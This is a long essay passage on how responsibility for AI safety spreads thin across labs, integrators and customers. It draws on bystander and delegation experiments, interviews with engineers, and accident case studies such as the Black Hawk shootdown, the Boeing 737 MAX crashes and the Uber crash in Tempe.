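In the first round, the first members of each sequence behaved much like people deciding alone, perhaps because they hoped to set an example or did not want to be the one who ruined the donation. Most of those who gave up their €10 then learned that somebody after them had kept theirs. In the second round, more than three-quarters of first members kept the money. If engineers respond the same way, a lab's safety team that delays a release to add safeguards, then finds that customers switched them off, may put less effort into the next release.

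People also greatly overestimated their own influence. When group members decided at the same time, 41.7 per cent gave up the money, so the chance that any given seven would all do so was 0.417⁷, or about 0.2 per cent. Nearly everyone guessed a higher figure. Falk and colleagues note that selfish choices might have been even more common if people had known the true figure. Telling engineers how little their own refusal would change could therefore make them less careful.

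In the charity game, a single selfish choice ruined the donation, whereas in the claims case a single careful act by the lab, the connector company, the consultancy or the insurer would have prevented the 400 refusals. In that respect the claims case is more like the seizure, where one helper was enough. A team downstream of a bad update can also still catch the error, unlike a player who learns that the donation is gone. The Bonn experiments are a better match for a supplier deciding whether to sell a component for a harmful use when the customer could easily buy it elsewhere.

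Falk and colleagues advise organisations to attribute responsibility to individuals. Their results support giving those individuals control as well as naming them, because participants who decided alone in Bonn controlled what happened to the mouse or the donation. A named owner who cannot stop a release lacks that kind of control.

### Handing the decision to somebody else

Companies often divide responsibility by hiring another firm or passing a decision to another team. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

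In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied who gets the blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave one of them, the decider, a choice between two ways of dividing 20 points, which were worth money. The fair division gave everyone five. The unfair one gave the decider and a deputy nine each and the other two players, the receivers, one each. The decider could also pass the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. Afterwards a receiver could spend one point to take up to seven points away from the others.

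When a deputy chose the unfair division, receivers punished mainly the deputy and barely punished the decider who had delegated the choice. Deciders seemed to expect this, because they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it was not. About 40 per cent of deputies chose the unfair division, often enough to make delegation the most profitable option for the decider. In a ten-round version, receivers did not learn to punish deciders more, and delegation became more common.

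The receivers in Zurich mostly did not hold people responsible for decisions they had delegated, although Rickover told Congress that a person who delegates a responsibility still has it. If managers, customers and journalists react as the receivers did, a company can escape some blame for a risky decision by letting a contractor make it, and then has less reason to check what the contractor decides.

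The deputies had a free choice, unlike the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. The experiment left out every good reason for delegating, such as the contractor's greater skill. It shows that people will delegate to avoid punishment, but not how often insurers hire consultancies for that reason.

When Bartling and Fischbacher let people delegate a decision to a die roll, some of the blame still shifted, but less than when they delegated to another person. A language model differs from both, so the result doesn't show how much blame a company could shift by letting a model decide.

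### From laboratories to engineering teams

Engineers rarely face one-off emergencies together. Most of their shared work is ordinary, and the closest research is on social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. Karau and Williams reviewed 78 studies in 1993 and found this tendency across many kinds of task and people. It depended heavily on the circumstances, including whether anyone could evaluate each person's contribution, whether the task seemed meaningful, and how well people expected their co-workers to perform. A manager can change the first of these fairly easily, for example by recording tests under each engineer's name rather than only in a team total, so that it's easier to notice when someone does less.

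Engineers are also paid to do particular tasks, whereas nobody in the seizure experiment had a job to do. Darley and Latané deliberately removed the experimenter from the scene because he would have been the obvious person to take charge. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what an engineer will do when her employer has assigned her a task and checks on it. It is more relevant to work that falls outside everyone's job, as the re-test did in the claims case. Pay can make such work even less likely to get done if managers reward only the features a team ships.

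Within a company, most engineers know their colleagues and can ask whether anyone has run a test, which ought to help. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect among bystanders who were not strangers, and Darley and Latané thought that letting participants talk to each other might have counteracted the diffusion. Across company boundaries, conditions are closer to those in the intercom experiment. An engineer at the insurer sees a list of names in the shared channel but doesn't know what those people are doing.

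Spending longer on a project could make engineers more or less likely to act. Over months, they can notice a problem, ask about it and see what earlier neglect has led to, but they can also learn that nobody else reacts to release notes. In the Bonn experiment, group members became noticeably more selfish after a single disappointing round, while people deciding alone hardly changed. However, two rounds in an afternoon are a poor guide to a year on the same project, where a careless engineer can lose colleagues' respect or a promotion.

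The most serious difference is probably that engineers face no visible emergency. Even with the sound of a man choking in their headphones, 26 of the 65 students who filled in a checklist afterwards ticked that they had not known exactly what was happening. Engineers looking at a misread date have much less to go on. The presence of other people has been found to matter less when danger is obvious, which suggests that it may matter more here, since an engineer who isn't sure there is a problem can take her colleagues' silence as a sign that there isn't one.

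But many engineers might ignore a dull release note even if they were its only reader. If a sole reader had only a 10 per cent chance of re-running the claims test, at least nine-tenths of the inaction would have nothing to do with the other eleven people. To measure the other recipients' effect, a company could randomly assign each notice to go to one engineer or to twelve, then compare how often anyone runs the test. Meta has run a related experiment with its code reviewers.

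## Do AI engineers lack a sense of duty, or knowledge and control?

An engineer might ignore the lab's release note even if she were its only reader. She may think that the insurer's claims are none of her business. Or she may care about them but not know that the assistant depends on how the model reads a date, or have no way to test it. Naming her as the owner could give her a sense of duty. But if she lacks knowledge or control, naming her would only decide whom to blame, unless the company also gave her the old claims, an account of what had changed and the power to stop automatic refusals.

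Researchers have mostly studied this question by asking engineers. Of the 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two were controlled experiments, so the studies contain much more evidence of what engineers say than of what they do.

### The interviews by Widder and Nafus

In 27 interviews, Widder and Nafus asked AI engineers about harms their work might enable, and later research on AI supply chains often builds on these interviews. The study appeared online in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and in a journal in 2023. The participants worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and included employees of eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. All but one were men. Widder and Nafus found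 some of them through existing contacts and referrals, so readers cannot infer from the sample how common an attitude is.

Participants at every stage of the supply chain consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that somebody outside their own team should deal with it.

Near the top, an academic had developed a general procedure for optimising machine-learning models. When asked whether any use of it would concern him, he could think only of the ways people can abuse machine learning in general. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He didn't know how he could stop the harm, because he "didn't make the gun".

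An engineer in the middle of the chain built machine-translation demonstrations from an open-source framework and existing models. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, since other people had written it. He did not check the translations for bias, because his audience cared about speed and accuracy figures, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias already. He believed the client who deployed the service had the final responsibility.

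At the bottom of the chain, a technical lead worked for a company that sold virtual-reality services to defence clients. Programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He sometimes had to join those conversations and thought he shouldn't have to. He also worried about his product's dependence on headsets from Facebook, further up the chain, and said the company was building on sand.

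The participants believed that engineers gain control as a product gets closer to a specific use. If a lack of control were the whole explanation, the engineers closest to that use should have accepted the most responsibility. The technical lead accepted some because his company vetted its customers, which the academic could not do. But he preferred to leave questions about the customers' purposes to his colleagues, so more control did not by itself make him feel responsible.

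### Tasks outside the job description

Some participants said they had not acted simply because nobody had asked them to. One had no time in his working week for responsible AI because nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A user-experience researcher left ethics assessments to software engineers because filling them in "was not my role", although he talked to customers and thought his answers might be more useful than an engineer's. Both men would probably have acted if a manager had given them the task and some time for it.

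Assigning responsibility to other participants would not have been enough. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the lighting in an X-ray machine affected his images, and had never seen the machine. Better documentation might not have helped him much, because he lacked the background to interpret it. An engineer making a speech-recognition benchmark could not answer questions about secure storage, which only the IT department understood. A third participant, who worked on body scanners, was confused that an assessment included questions about the wider product and business, since answering them seemed to exceed his authority.

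Some companies did assign this work, but to people with little influence. On one team, a contractor wrote the first model card. A contractor on another team resented having to finish ethics tasks that permanent staff had left undone. Both teams could say who was doing the paperwork, but these contractors were poorly placed to find out what happened to the models later or to change them.

### What made engineers feel responsible again

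Contact with customers sometimes drew engineers' attention to harm. The body-scanning team held sessions to imagine how users might have bad experiences, and changed the design after trials. Team members also scanned their own bodies and discussed how they felt about the results. The participant who described this credited trust within the team rather than company policy.

Reputation mattered too. One company cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using its software unethically. The participant who described this thought the owners acted because bad publicity hurts profits. Other engineers feared for their own reputations.

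Friends and family could ask engineers harder questions than managers did. One engineer worked on a general-purpose framework, far from any particular use. When people asked whether his work helped drones to kill, he found it hard to answer because AI did have that use. He already knew this, and being asked gave him no more control, but it made him consider his own part in the harm.

Nearly half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their company or industry. These rules gave them a shared vocabulary and a procedure to follow, at least for the harms they covered. A researcher on military AI worried about measurable bias in cyber weapons, but less about bias in how customers chose their targets.

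One engineer acted on something her job did not require her to know. A client wanted her team to build what it called "object tracking" for a garment factory. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept the project at low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person to inspect the footage.

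The drone question suggests that engineers often have a sense of duty that their job does not require them to act on. The factory videos support the view that they need to see the harm. Engineers also differ in how much they want to know about the use of their software. The technical lead at the virtual-reality company welcomed his distance from customers, while another participant wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose.

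### How service contracts divide control

Cobbe and colleagues give two reasons to take complaints about missing knowledge and control seriously. The first is the accountability horizon, which limits what each firm can see. The second is that providers who sell hosted models keep control of the models, while the integrator chooses what to send to the model and what to do with the answer.

Providers typically use standard contracts, at least for smaller customers, and bill per request. They do little or no checking of who the customers are or what they intend to do. An engineer at a small customer therefore usually cannot negotiate for a better explanation of an update.

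Firms in such a chain may not know about each other or have agreed to produce anything together. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which in turn uses other people's thermometers. An engineer at the thermostat company can notice an odd forecast but would struggle to trace it to one broken thermometer. The links also keep changing, so a careful map would soon be out of date.

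*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications, reaches the same conclusion about newer products: no provider, integrator, deployer or overseer has a complete view of the system's behaviour or risks.

But this ignorance is partly a business decision. A provider could ask its customers how they plan to use the model, though that would cost money and might deter some of them. Its engineers may truthfully say that they do not know, even though their employer could have found out.

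### Whether upstream fixes survive downstream changes

An engineer who finds and fixes a problem may still be unable to make the fix last. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics and experiments to study what happens when one organisation trains a model and another fine-tunes it by training it further on its own data.

The main experiment by Hopkins and colleagues used photographs of land birds and water birds. Most of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could learn to rely on the background to identify the bird. The background stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, and a model counted as fair if it treated the two backgrounds alike by some statistical measure, such as equal false positive rates. The researchers trained base models with fairness penalties of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned them, again with fairness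 penalties. They trained more than 10,000 models in all.

A fairness constraint in the base model did not guarantee a fair final model, because the downstream developer could undo it. Even so, the stronger the constraint was, the more accuracy the downstream developer had to give up for a given level of fairness. The upstream choice of fairness measure affected this trade-off more than the downstream choice did.

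Engineers on both sides could therefore say with some truth that they did not control the result, since the upstream engineer cannot ensure that a fix survives and the downstream engineer cannot fully undo the effects of an earlier design choice. The experiment used small image classifiers, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in language models. The same general problem applies to safety. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a developer who modifies a model can weaken its original safety features or make it more capable of harm, sometimes unintentionally.

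Hopkins and colleagues also define "dispersed control", which exists when an upstream change alters a product and the downstream developer cannot restore the earlier behaviour by changing its own component. This definition helps to check an engineer's claim to be powerless. In the claims case, the consultancy could not change the model, but it could probably have restored the correct reading by telling the model that the day comes first, so control over that fault was not dispersed.

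### How knowledge degrades along a chain

The same study examines what happens to explanations as firms pass them along. Suppose an employer must explain why its hiring software rejected an applicant. One supplier's model reads the application, another extracts information from it and a third predicts how good the candidate is. The employer can examine only its own model, so it has to combine its explanation with those from the suppliers.

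Each explanation estimates how a small change in the input would alter the output. Estimates contain errors, and combining them can make the errors larger. Let *e* be the expected squared error in the explanation from the first firm, and let *d* be the number of firms in a single line. Hopkins and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most

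*C*ᵈ⁻¹*e* + *K*(1 + *C* + *C*² + … + *C*ᵈ⁻²)

*C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. With invented values of *C* = 2, *K* = 1 and *e* = 1, the limit is 1 for one firm, 3 for two, 7 for three and 15 for four. The limit grows exponentially only if *C* is greater than 1, and it levels off if *C* is less than 1.

In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, explanations got worse as chains became longer or each model had more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed the employer's explanation would also have had to change more to get accepted than one given an accurate explanation. The employer's engineers could give this misleading advice even if they took their duty seriously and did their part well.

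They could avoid this by sending the suppliers' models hundreds or thousands of test requests for each explanation. Hopkins and colleagues assume firms would rarely do so, because the charges could rise by several orders of magnitude. An apparent lack of knowledge may therefore be a decision not to pay for it, which an engineer usually cannot make alone.

### Whether the older findings still hold

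Engineers' awareness of ethical issues has grown since the first interview studies. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who did not consider fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Some believed their work raised no such problems. In more recent studies, practitioners can usually explain why these issues matter. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

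Lancaster and co-authors reported a similar change in their 2024 study of AI professionals' accountability for bias. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, their interviewees said they had become more aware of issues such as fairness and transparency since starting to work on AI. But the review also found that many practitioners still lacked training, expertise and support from their organisations. Rising awareness only slightly weakens the explanation that engineers lack a sense of duty, because a person can know that bias matters and still expect a colleague to deal with it.

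In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software around models others have trained. They interviewed 16 developers, 13 of whom worked with language, and surveyed another 86. The developers were generally well aware of possible failures, such as invented answers and leaked data, but often did too little about them, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. They complained of poor documentation, gaps in their own knowledge and a lack of concrete guidance.

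These complaints fit the view that developers lack knowledge. They do not show a lack of control, since a developer has the most control over a supplier's model before choosing it, when rejecting it may be easy. The sample may also make developers look more conscientious than they are. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and only 13 attended an interview. The other interviewees came from the researchers' own network.

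A larger survey found managers spreading responsibility widely. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, questioned 414 people from 43 countries in August and September 2024. About a quarter of them had no experience of developing AI. The survey asked 61 managers who was primarily responsible for ensuring that their company followed AI ethics principles, and let them choose more than one answer:

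| Responsible party | Managers who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI development team | 39 (64%) |
| Upper management | 39 (64%) |
| AI ethics committee | 26 (43%) |
| Internal legal and compliance team | 26 (43%) |

At least 17 managers must have chosen both the development team and upper management. They may have been describing a sensible division of work, but their answers do not show who would decide if the two disagreed.

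Some of the written answers resembled those from the earlier interviews. One manager wrote that the company built what clients required and "cannot control the end usage". A security specialist relied on common sense but said that other departments handled ethical concerns. Yet 68 per cent of the respondents with development experience said they always or often considered ethical principles, and 64 per cent of the developers were at least moderately confident about making ethical decisions.

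Such answers may be too flattering. One AI researcher admitted to Baldwin and colleagues that the ethics statements in his or her papers were lies and repeated the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. Anyone who judged this researcher by counting ethics statements would have wrongly concluded that he or she was conscientious.

A survey of practising engineers also gives more direct evidence that some lack a sense of duty. In *Who is responsible for eliminating technology bias?*, Vinson describes the survey, by Erin Cech, a sociologist at the University of Michigan. About a third of the engineers did not believe that technology could be biased. Those who strongly separated technical work from social and political matters were less likely to recognise bias or to think that addressing it was part of their job. The survey was not limited to AI engineers, and the link does not prove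 that separating the two causes inaction, but the results do show that some engineers reject the duty itself, without citing a lack of control.

Staff whose whole job is AI ethics can have a sense of duty and a formal assignment but lack control over the product. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reports that ethics workers in technology companies often had no authority to require a review. Product teams could refuse to work with them, or consult them too late for more than a few fixes. When ethics workers asked to delay a launch, the manager in charge sometimes said no, and the product went out anyway.

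The older findings therefore seem to hold for many teams that build on other firms' models. There is much less evidence on AI agents, since none of these studies focused on teams that build them. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so its builders may foresee less of what it will do. But they decide which tools and permissions it gets, so they have more control over it than the academic had over his optimisation method.

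### Excuses and real limits

*Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's review of the research, lists four common barriers: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, modularity and organisational culture. The first two are compatible explanations, but they do not apply equally to every case. The last column below is a judgement about what each person could reasonably have done.

| Person | Stated obstacle | What was still possible |
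|---|---|---|
| Translation engineer | Others built the framework, and the client deploys the service | Test the translations for bias, or choose another framework |
| Virtual-reality lead | Programme managers handle customers | Ask the programme managers about the customers' plans |
| Cancer-detection student | Did not understand the X-ray equipment | Ask a specialist, but not judge the images alone |
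| Ethics worker | Managers can refuse to delay a launch | Report the problem, but not stop the launch |

A missing sense of duty better explains the first two cases, while the student lacked knowledge and the ethics worker lacked control. Assigning responsibility on its own looks most promising for the first two.

An engineer's sincerity is weak evidence for either explanation. The translation engineer seemed to be stating facts as he saw them, and Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses. He had begun by apologising that his project was too simple to be of much use to research on ethics. The students in the seizure experiment were probably just as sincere when they denied that the other listeners had influenced them.

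A weak sense of duty and a lack of knowledge or control can also cause each other. An engineer who feels no duty has little reason to find out how customers use a model, and can then truthfully say she doesn't know. Another may start out worried, discover that no manager will delay a release, and gradually stop thinking of the harm as her concern. If interviewed years later, both could give much the same answer.

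### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A company with many AI products could learn more by varying duty and control separately. It could plant the same kind of fault in test copies of its products, so that no customer is harmed, and send each team one of four notices at random. It would then record whether each team either corrects the fault or switches to human review within a week.

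| Notice | If only duty is missing | If only knowledge and control are missing |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary release note | Few teams act | Few teams act |
| The note and a named owner | Many act | Few act |
| The note, examples of the errors and a switch to human review | Few act | Many act |
| All of these | Many act | Many act |

If teams lack both, only the last notice should make much difference. If that notice fails too, the more likely causes are a lack of time or managers who reward other work.

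A named owner might look for the missing knowledge, so the company should also record what people try. An owner who asks the supplier for details and requests access to the old claims, but gets neither, faces a real limit. One who never asks may be indifferent, or may have learned from earlier refusals that asking is useless. Giving that person the examples and the switch would help show which explanation is right.

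## What accidents show about divided duties and about blame

Accidents involve real danger and often follow years in which the same arrangements seemed to work, whereas an experiment with planted faults lasts only a week and endangers nobody. Researchers cannot isolate one cause in an accident as they can in an experiment, but investigators often record in detail who had which task and what each person believed about the others.

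The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. Such systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a DC-10 airliner whose tail engine exploded in 1989. Shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up. The claims assistant is more loosely coupled, because an insurer can reverse a wrong refusal weeks later.

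The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Operators' mistakes open some holes, but designers and managers may have opened others years earlier. In the claims case, the lab's benchmarks, the consultancy's test and the insurer's weekly refusal rate were all defences, but the misread date got through each of them.

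Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the booster rockets, had advised against launching because of the cold. Their managers overruled them during a telephone conference with NASA staff, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the objection. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions keep information from people who need it, even when nobody intends to hide anything.

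### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters and helicopters were part of the same operation, which had protected Kurdish refugees for three years. An AWACS radar plane was controlling both flights, and its crew knew the helicopters had entered the no-fly zone.

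The F-15 pilots twice told the AWACS controllers that they had found unknown aircraft. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the controllers first replied that they had no radar contacts there. The second time, a controller could see something at that position but did not say that it might be friendly. The lead pilot flew past and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. He asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman answered "tally two" and later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

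Several people had a duty that could have prevented the attack:

| Person or group | Duty | Belief on the day |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | Identify unknown aircraft and report them to the command officer on the AWACS | No friendly helicopters were in the zone |
| Controller for flights to and from the zone | Hand aircraft over to the zone controller at the border | The helicopters would stay near the border |
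| Zone controller | Control friendly aircraft in the zone | Did not know the helicopters were there |
| Surveillance crew | Track unidentified aircraft throughout the zone | The other controllers tracked everything in the zone |
| Command officer on the AWACS | Stop fighters from attacking when necessary | The pilots would ask for guidance first |
| Task force commander | Coordinate Army and Air Force flights | All the fighter pilots received the helicopters' schedules |

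The commander's belief was reasonable, because he flew with an F-16 squadron whose briefings included the helicopter flights. The briefings included them only because the squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the information. The F-15 squadron did not have it.

Air Force regulations made the surveillance crew responsible for unidentified aircraft, but the surveillance crew and the other controllers each said the job belonged to the other group. There was similar confusion about who could stop an attack. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, the command officer on the AWACS had that authority, although the commander of the operation's air forces testified that the officer did not.

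Scott Snook, a US Army officer, applied Darley and Latané's idea of diffusion of responsibility to the AWACS crew. Several crew members could have warned the pilots, and each could leave it to somebody else. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". He also describes "practical drift", in which units slowly replace written procedures with local habits that work on most days. For example, the controllers had stopped handing over helicopters at the border, probably because most of these flights spent little time in the zone.

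Diffusion of responsibility seems to best fit the "shadow crew", experienced staff who flew with each new AWACS crew to answer questions and point out mistakes. On the day of the shootdown, one was taking a break in the galley, and another had gone to the rest area to read and nap. They knew a full crew was at work, but nobody can say whether they would have stayed at the screens without one.

It does not fit the zone controller well, because he could not warn anyone about helicopters he did not know were there. Snook attributes the controller's ignorance partly to a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues disagree, pointing out that controllers usually kept control of helicopters at the border even when they sat side by side.

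Within 24 hours, commanders began making changes, including adding helicopter flight times to the daily flight orders. This gave the F-15 pilots information they had lacked, which would have helped regardless of how responsible anyone felt.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading.

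Boeing had to design the function safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees it authorised to act on its behalf. Airlines were responsible for maintenance and training, and pilots had to take over if the automation failed.

Each of these groups relied on another. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in MCAS and switch off the motor it used, although most pilots had never heard of MCAS. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know that Boeing had made it much more powerful.

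The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it gave the FAA. Different documents covered different pieces of it. Nobody tested the updated claims assistant as a whole either.

Information also failed to pass between two crews at the same airline. The Indonesian aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the motor and landed safely. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the crew's log entry did not mention the most important warning or how they had regained control, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew.

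Diffusion of responsibility explains only part of this. The House committee found that Boeing staff had decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed. These people made a safety task harder for others to do, rather than leaving it to others in the belief that it would get done. Assigning responsibilities more clearly would not have removed Boeing's commercial reason to avoid extra training.

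### The test car in Tempe

In 2018, an Uber car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Elish used the crash to show how blame can fall on a safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, examined how the designers and the driver had depended on each other.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported the agency's finding that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but its designers had left emergencies to the driver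 and prevented the system from braking hard when that could only make a crash less severe.

The driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

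Uber had removed other safeguards. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because, Streetsblog reports, that system was incompatible with the self-driving software at the time. Five months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before tests began, and the federal government asked only for voluntary self-assessments.

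The driver had a clear, named duty and could have braked, so this case differs from the purest examples of a moral crumple zone. But Uber had given one person a task that people do badly and then hardly checked whether she was doing it. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's braking available. Of these measures, only the attention monitoring acts mainly on the driver's motivation, and it also catches unintentional lapses.

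### The Drift breach and a disputed connector

In August 2025, attackers stole business data through Drift, Salesloft's AI chat assistant for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their records on Salesforce, a platform for managing sales. The attackers had stolen access tokens, the digital keys that let one program use another, so they could enter as if they were Drift. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

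Salesforce said the problem came from the app's connection to its platform, not from a flaw in the platform itself. Salesloft at first told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected, but Google soon warned that every token stored in Drift might be compromised. Salesloft's investigation later found that intruders had been in its code repository months earlier. Several customers announced that the breach involved an outside supplier and that their own products were safe.

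Most of these statements were accurate, but together they left people whose details had leaked with no obvious firm to hold responsible. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the affected customers, instead said, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use," and then apologised to its own customers.

Some customers could also protect themselves when a supplier failed. Okta, which sells login software, reported that attackers had tried to use its token and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. A customer without that restriction could truthfully say that Salesloft had lost the token, even if the customer could have blocked the attackers itself. The public statements do not show whether such a customer's engineers had overlooked the setting, could not use it with Drift, or thought that Salesloft or Salesforce was handling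 it.

A smaller disagreement involved a model provider more directly. It concerned the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to tools and data. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported a flaw in a sample connector that Anthropic had published with the standard and that developers had copied more than 5,000 times. Anthropic had already archived the sample and regarded it as a demonstration, so it planned no fix. That left the developers who had copied the code to fix it themselves, and some of them may have assumed that code from a leading lab was safe to build on.

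### Why accidents are hard to learn from

Investigators study the days when accidents happen. An Air Combat Command official said that inquiries into the Black Hawk shootdown had identified more than 130 mistakes, but nobody has counted mistakes as carefully for an uneventful day over northern Iraq. Many of the same mistakes may have happened every week. Divided duties are also so common that they will be present in almost any accident, whether or not they made it more likely.

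Knowing the outcome changes how people judge the decisions that led to it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average. Those who were told that the British had won estimated that this had seemed about 57 per cent likely beforehand, on average. An investigator who knows that the helicopters were friendly may likewise judge the controllers' silence too harshly.

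Leveson and colleagues point out that the main accounts of the shootdown explain it very differently because each focuses on different factors. Accidents are therefore better evidence of how a duty can go undone than of how often this happens. The surveillance crew and the controllers show that two groups can each believe a written duty belongs to the other. Only a comparison with similar crews could show whether a clearer rule would have made them act.

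### When more safeguards make a system less safe

Adding a backup check in response to a long list of missed chances can do harm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, described three ways this can happen in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after US officials had responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by calling for more guards at nuclear sites.

The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables all the backups at once. Downer gives an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. An engine therefore has a 99 per cent chance of not exploding and a 9 per cent chance of failing without an explosion. With *n* independent engines, the chance of a safe flight is

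0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no engine explodes, and the second subtracts the chance that all of them fail without exploding. One engine gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster, two give 2.8 per cent and four give 3.9 per cent. The second engine greatly reduces the risk, but the third and fourth add more danger than they remove.

Sagan's second mechanism, "social shirking", is diffusion of responsibility among the guards. Engineers can usually assume that a spare engine does not behave differently because there are other engines, but a guard who knows that colleagues are on duty may pay less attention. In passages quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan says that technical writing on reliability rarely considers this effect.

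The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan sees the Challenger launch as an example. Two rubber O-rings sealed each critical joint in the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold would stop the first from sealing properly. All four senior managers at Thiokol dropped their opposition to the launch after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold affected both rings. Vaughan puts more weight on NASA's rules and engineering culture, which had gradually led staff to accept damage to the seals as normal. Sagan objects that this does not explain why nobody demanded more time that night. The two explanations are compatible, since people used to a risk may also find a backup reassuring.

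How much harm shirking does depends on how strong it is. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on this. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fraction, such as 0.85 or 0.95. If the guards act independently, the chance that at least one stops an attack is:

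| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points each time | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Guards shirk under both Sagan's assumption and Bunn's milder one, but six guards are useless under the first and nearly perfect under the second. Bunn adds that having more guards can make each more willing to act. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might have persuaded them to stay. Similarly, an engineer who believes one objection alone won't stop a release may find it easier to object alongside four colleagues.

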